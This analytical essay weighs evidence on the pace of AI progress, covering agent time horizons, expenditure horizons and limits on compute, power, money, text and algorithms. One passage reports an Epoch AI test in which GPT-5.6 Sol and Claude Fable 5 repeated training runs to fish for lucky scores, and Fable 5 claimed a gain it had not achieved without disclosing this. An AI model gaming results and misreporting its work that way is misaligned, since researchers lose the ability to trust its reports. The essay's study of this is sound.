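METR's models also work alone, but they get complete instructions. An OpenAI researcher may give an agent a vague request and correct it later, which would count as a failure in the November figures. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. In October, agents completed 35% of such tasks alone. If that proportion also held in October, agents completed more than 70% of them when researchers could step in.

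The two sets of hours may not be equivalent either. METR times people who have never seen the project, while an OpenAI researcher knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume that familiarity, OpenAI might estimate 30 minutes for a task that METR would call two hours long. METR (2026) lists this kind of context among the ways its tasks differ from real work, along with how well defined and how messy they are.

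Another difference is that some real requests are impossible, because the data are missing or the idea can't work. Naam lists impossible tasks among his critics' objections, and a few of them can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. His ratio implies that OpenAI's models had a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours at 80% success, or about 26 hours at 50% if *b* is 1. If 19% of the tasks are impossible, the models must complete almost 99% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% of all tasks. The formula predicts that success rate only for tasks of about 20 minutes or less. The 80% horizon therefore shrinks 20-fold, while the 50% horizon falls only from 26 hours to 16.

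The gap between benchmark results and real work remains even if, as critics also told Naam, the ECI is the wrong measure or Anthropic is far ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, measured directly on METR's tasks rather than converted from the ECI, was about 15 minutes in early 2025. More than a year later, OpenAI's agents had a slightly shorter horizon on real work, despite using far better models. A lead by Anthropic would matter little to a comparison between OpenAI's models and OpenAI's work, though it would be a good reason not to assume that the figures hold for Anthropic.

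Naam's comparison is a fair guide to how long a job a researcher can hand to an AI and usually get back finished. But it overstates how much benchmarks exaggerate AI's skill, because vague instructions, impossible requests and different ways of counting hours all widen the gap.

A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a horizon of 12 minutes because the intern's tasks are well defined and a person directs it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central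 to AI development.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) similarly concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, although AI automates some parts. Google's figure of 9 minutes is close to OpenAI's 12, but this confirms little unless the two companies count success the same way.

### Whether real work improves more slowly

Naam argues that the slopes differ too, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The last two rows below are a rough check, calculated by applying METR's formula to the two success rates EconoTimes reports for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

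| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2-fold |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 2.7-fold |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months in METR's November update but faster than the seven months in its original trend. The 80% horizon barely grows. Naam's choice of the 80% horizon therefore affects both of his conclusions. At 50% success, the gap in level is about 12-fold (26 hours versus 2.2) instead of 33-fold, and the gap in slope is fairly small.

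Both rows could be accurate. Between March and October, *b* fell from 1.0 to about 0.7, so task length had less effect on whether agents succeeded. That would happen if agents got much better at long tasks but kept failing at some tasks of every length, perhaps because they hadn't been given the information they needed. A company that checks all of AI's work would care more about the 50% horizon, while one that wants to leave AI unattended would care more about the 80% horizon or a stricter one.

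The calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie far outside them. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they give to agents. The table understates progress if they now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit agents. OpenAI says that delegation has shifted towards longer and higher-level tasks, which makes an understatement somewhat more likely. The company could check by giving new models a fixed sample of old requests.

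METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Newer models are therefore making some research faster even when a person does part of it. But all participants did the same task, and a computer could measure the result, so the pilot provides little evidence about messier work.

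### Work that a program can't grade

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can grade, so models should improve fastest on the kind of task that most benchmarks contain. This is a reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than performance on real work. The newsletter Understanding AI observes that benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike a lot of human work. METR (2026) concludes that it is hard to design a gradable test that doesn't overestimate real performance, because doing so means building more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do.

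In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend more on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and to rate philosophical arguments. The researchers didn't consider any of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at rating the arguments, according to Newsroom America.

These results are good evidence of a gap in current ability, at least for this kind of work, but weaker evidence about how fast models are improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than being useful to METR, or the two findings would contradict each other. Models have evidently improved, but two verbal grades aren't enough to tell how fast, or whether the gain is larger or smaller than a year's progress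 in coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

METR's tests of individual models show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it used poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

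The gap could be a delay or a lasting difference. If skills learned on gradable tasks spread to other work after a year or so, models' judgement will trail their coding by about that long and then improve at a similar pace. If they don't spread, the gap will keep growing until developers find another way to train judgement. Sayash Kapoor called METR's more creative tests a welcome change and said he wasn't surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks. Telling a delay from a lasting difference will take several years of consistent human ratings, and barely two years of them exist so far.

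### Measuring AI's contribution in dollars

In July 2026 METR proposed another measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. Unlike a time horizon, the measure counts partial improvements and includes the cost of computing for experiments.

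METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two of the contest's most active contributors gave answers implying that cutting the training time by 1% takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from the contest's 78th record, 85.56 seconds.

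The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. People spending $3,000 would have cut the time by about 1.2%, or one second. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested the final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thinks the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

Running an agent twice may not double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those quickly, and a second run finds little left. This is a reason not to add up an AI's successes on short tasks and treat the total as progress on a long project. For the same reason, agents could get much faster at the improvements they already know how to find without extending their expenditure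 horizon very far.

The dollar figures are rough because the human cost is based on only two interviews and METR's set-up wasted money by running too many experiments. If AI companies have trained their models on this contest, the agents will look better than they would on a new problem. The test also leaves out people working with AI, who may do far better than either alone. Because the contest has a clear score, it can't show how AI would handle a project with a vague goal.

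METR's data show the expenditure horizon rising from nothing to a few thousand dollars between older and newer models, but a rise from zero has no doubling time. The measure may also stop working when it matters most, because it assumes that an agent's progress eventually flattens enough for a person to catch up. If agents become better value than people at every budget, there will be no budget at which a person catches up, and so no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened across frontier AI research, it would count as automated AI research by many definitions.

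## Whether computing, data and research can keep growing

Scores and success rates show how capable AI has become, but not what keeps it improving. A forecaster can instead list the inputs behind a trend, measure how fast each one grows, estimate how long that growth can last, and find the input that has to slow first. For AI, the inputs are computing (with the chips, power and money it needs), training data, and research into better methods. This approach can reveal a coming slowdown before any score does. The dates it predicts are usually less certain than they look, because people find ways around limits.

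In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by 2030. Power was the tightest limit, allowing a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 used. The next tightest were chip production, data, and the time signals take to pass through a very large cluster, in that order.

Developers are roughly on course for training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. Our World in Data, drawing on Epoch AI's database, finds that training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. If growth continued at the same rate, runs would reach that level in the spring of 2030. Growth has been uneven, though. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to match the jumps between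 earlier GPT models. OpenAI didn't attempt a run of that size in 2025, but GPT-6 Astra came close a year later. This is only a rough check, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest.

### Chips, power and construction

The leading companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips also improved, so OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth in the world total will probably slow, because it can't stay faster for long than growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. Josh You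 reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the latter has been only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had perhaps 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. They reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expand at the same pace.

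Power and building sites could hold them back earlier. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, two more years at the same growth rate would take it to 75, about 15% of the electricity the United States now generates. A usable site needs a large grid connection, permits and equipment as well as land. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack is leasing 1.43 gigawatts at five sites, mostly from developers that already had these things.

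New chips also take years to arrive in quantity. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expected OpenAI to have enough of Nvidia's GB200-class systems only in mid to late 2026, more than two years after Nvidia announced them. These delays help forecasters because companies must order most of the computing for 2028 well beforehand, so a slowdown should show up in contracts and construction before it affects any model.

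### What slower growth in computing would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a slowdown would delay METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need computing as well. If the horizon and computing have both grown exponentially, it follows that

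growth rate of the horizon = *c* × growth rate of computing,

where *c* is a constant estimated from past data and both growth rates are slopes on a logarithmic chart.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. A horizon of one month at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown begins.

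Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Horizons rose with training compute in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart, and one shared slope explained 91% of the variation within families. The lines flattened slightly at the top, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

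The newer data fit the model less well. METR's horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months instead of every seven, although computing has kept growing at about its old rate, so *c* can't have stayed constant. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the faster trend continues from there, the horizon will reach one working month in the spring of 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The formula is still useful for roughly estimating how the slowdown would affect later milestones. If growth in computing fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.4.

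### Frontier models from smaller training runs

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. This seems to weaken the case that computing is the driver of progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, and that training compute is a poorer guide to the pace of progress than outsiders assume.

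The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). But "most" allows for exceptions, and Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The statement also excludes unreleased models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) counts three on Anthropic's charts, the latest well ahead of anything the company sells. Outsiders can't verify the statement, but it fits what Anthropic told Ethan Mollick in 2025. According to Mollick's note, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

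If the statement is right, a forecaster who tracks only the largest training runs is using the wrong measure. Computing could still matter a lot, though. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs $140 million. That is a small part of the nearly $10 billion a quarter that Anthropic now spends on computing. Most of the money must go to serving customers and to experiments, and researchers find better algorithms through experiments. McCandlish still describes computing as the basis of AI research.

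Whitfill and colleagues' measure, which counts computing used for experiments as well as training, is therefore better than the size of the final run. Outsiders rarely see how companies divide their computing between the two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how companies allocate their computing, which would help more than another estimate of a single model's FLOP.

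### Money

The large cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Epoch AI finds that their capital spending grows about 70% a year and already takes up most of their operating profits. It estimates the industry's total spending at about $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output.

That can't support fourfold growth for long. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so quadrupling production each year takes 4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times as much money. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would have to reach about $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. It doesn't predict an abrupt stop, because even with a flat budget, companies would keep adding chips and could still train new models on the ones they had.

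The leading developers' sales have so far kept up with their costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Anthropic's share was about $65 billion, more than the $40 billion a year it was spending on computing, although its revenue figure is inflated by including the cloud providers' cut. Revenue is a poor early warning of a plateau, because sales would keep rising for a while after models stopped improving, as more businesses adopted them.

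Developers also borrow to expand their computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of it. The largest group of protected lenders accepted 5.75% interest, while unprotected lenders wanted 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing.

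That was in August. AI shares then fell sharply, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters listed doubts about financing and returns among the causes. A fall in share prices doesn't cancel signed leases, and lenders are releasing the TPU money in about 16 stages, most of it by the summer of 2027. The fall would affect new deals first and would probably not affect training runs until 2028. The guarantees are the weak point because Broadcom and Google each back many projects at once, so doubts about either company would raise the cost of all of them.

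For now, buyers want more computing than they can get. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd) notes that the price of computing, which normally falls about 30% a year, rose 30% in four months in early 2026. Chips that are serving customers can't be used for research, so a shortage can slow progress even while the total supply of computing keeps growing.

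### Running out of text

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text (range: 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Datasets for language models were doubling about every eight months, according to the Stanford figures in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026).

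The rule that training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP links this limit to computing. Nesov guesses that developers now use about 60 tokens (*D*) for each parameter (*N*) that is active at a time. Putting *N* = *D* ÷ 60 into the rule gives

D = √(10 × C),

where *C* is the computing used in pretraining.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 32 trillion | 11% |
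| 9.4 × 10²⁶ (GPT-6 Astra's estimated total) | 97 trillion | 32% |
| 9 × 10²⁷ | 300 trillion | 100% |
| 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 1,200 trillion | 400% |

If computing for the largest training runs keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, those runs would need the whole stock of text by the spring of 2028. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that models learn almost as much from text repeated up to four times as from new text. Four passes would postpone the limit until early 2030, because the need for text grows only with the square root of computing. These dates depend on the size of the stock. If it is at the low end of Epoch AI's range, GPT-6 Astra would already have needed nearly all of it, though much less if reinforcement learning took up a good part of the model's computing.

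Synthetic text lets developers get more training out of the text they have. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that a model trained once on each of ten rewordings of a text answered 28.9% of factual questions correctly, against 23.8% for one trained on the original ten times. Rewording makes known facts easier to learn but doesn't add new ones. Developers get those by buying books and archives or paying specialists to write problems and solutions. Reinforcement learning depends less on text, since a model generates its own attempts. It needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many are left.

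The AI100 panel was therefore right that public text is getting scarce, but a shortage will probably make progress more expensive before it stops it. Better text has also improved small models more than better training recipes have, so losing this source of improvement would slow progress.

### Algorithms that need scale

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. These improvements may depend on growth in computing, so they might not continue without it.

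*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that. An earlier estimate put the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature contributed a further factor of less than ten. Most of the missing gain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computing, so a developer who had stayed at the scale of 2012 would have gained little from the switch.

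The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning or several newer techniques, according to a comment that appears to be by one of its authors and is quoted in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*.

Scale-dependence matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many models of this process depend on one ratio:

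r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs.

If *r* is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one come faster, whereas progress fizzles out if *r* is below 1. If past gains in efficiency came partly from larger training runs, estimates of *r* from past data are too high.

Davidson uses invented numbers to show how a company could correct for this. In his example, the company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, then uses new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a better one in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a smaller model with the new methods and 10²⁵ FLOP. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, so the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold.

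The difference is small only when *r* is far from 1, though Davidson regards it as small, particularly if companies measure their progress every few months. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would turn an *r* of 1.2 into 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Companies could settle the matter by publishing the real figures, as Davidson asks.

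### Whether AI can do the research

Research also needs people, and a company can't quadruple its staff of good researchers every year, but AI might fill the gap. Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 455* (2026) that AI already automates a major part of AI research, since most people Clark meets at the leading companies now write all their code with it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling about every month.

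Writing code is easier to hand over to AI than the rest of the research process. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of the whole process, from idea to result. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. The standard for comparison was a technique, published after the models' training data ended, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

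Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after correcting for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied known methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed a gain in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but neither model made it clear in its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the paper's result.

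This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace a research team in 2026, but weaker evidence of how far it was from doing so. Epoch AI compared the models with one successful human idea, and most human ideas fail too. A skilled researcher with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing, though they would hopefully have written up the results more honestly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies.

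AI can speed up research even if humans run it. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive speeds up AI progress only about 1.2 times, because they still have to wait for experiments. If progress scales as a power of research labour, the exponent is about 0.4 (1.6^0.4 ≈ 1.2), so ten times the labour would make progress about 2.5 times as fast. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is over the size of this exponent. Whitfill and colleagues' main model in effect sets it to zero, which rules out a software explosion by assumption.

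Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues that the loop in which better AI builds better AI is far too weak to sustain itself. By Naam's calculation, it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Naam's reasons include sharply diminishing returns, ideas that get harder to find, and the exponential growth in resources that developers already need to keep up their present pace.

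A simple version of the arithmetic shows what this would mean. If every improvement leads to a further one *f* times as large, the total is

1 + f + f² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − f).

A feedback loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has an *f* of 0.1 to 0.2, so it adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened without it. At an *f* of 1, total progress has no limit.

In September, Naam listed the absence of acceleration as evidence. METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakens that point. If AI multiplied the company's progress by 1.7, as METR's guess implies, *f* is about 0.4, which is at least twice Naam's figure but still well short of 1. The next question is whether *f* rises as AI takes over more of the work or falls as the easy discoveries run out. McCandlish expects progress to speed up even without much larger training runs. Naam admits that forecasters have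 repeatedly underestimated AI and asks for better data. Anson Ho and Whitfill also ask for better data, because they think both sides rely on shaky evidence and that experiments would do most to improve it.

### Limits and warning signs

The dates below assume that growth continues at its present rate until it reaches each limit. The dates aren't independent, because a shortage of money would slow growth in chips, power and experiments together.

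| Input | Growth now | Nearest limit | Likely date | Sign that it is binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developers' computing | About 4-fold a year | They run out of other companies' chips to take over, and growth falls to about 2.5-fold | 2028 to 2030 | Their computing grows no faster than the world's |
| Power and sites | 3-fold a year at OpenAI up to 2025, about 2.5-fold planned | Grid connections and construction | From 2027 | Data centres open late, and delivered chips wait for electricity |
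| Money | Capital spending up about 70% a year | Cloud companies' profits and lenders' confidence | 2027 to 2029 | Companies cut spending plans, or lenders refuse deals without guarantees |
| Public text | Datasets up about 2.8-fold a year | The largest runs need the whole stock | About 2028, or 2030 with four passes | Loss falls less than computing predicts, except where developers add new data |
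| Research | Efficiency up about 3.5-fold a year | Too little computing for experiments, and harder ideas | Unknown, but sooner if computing slows | Yearly gains shrink when developers compare methods at a fixed training size |
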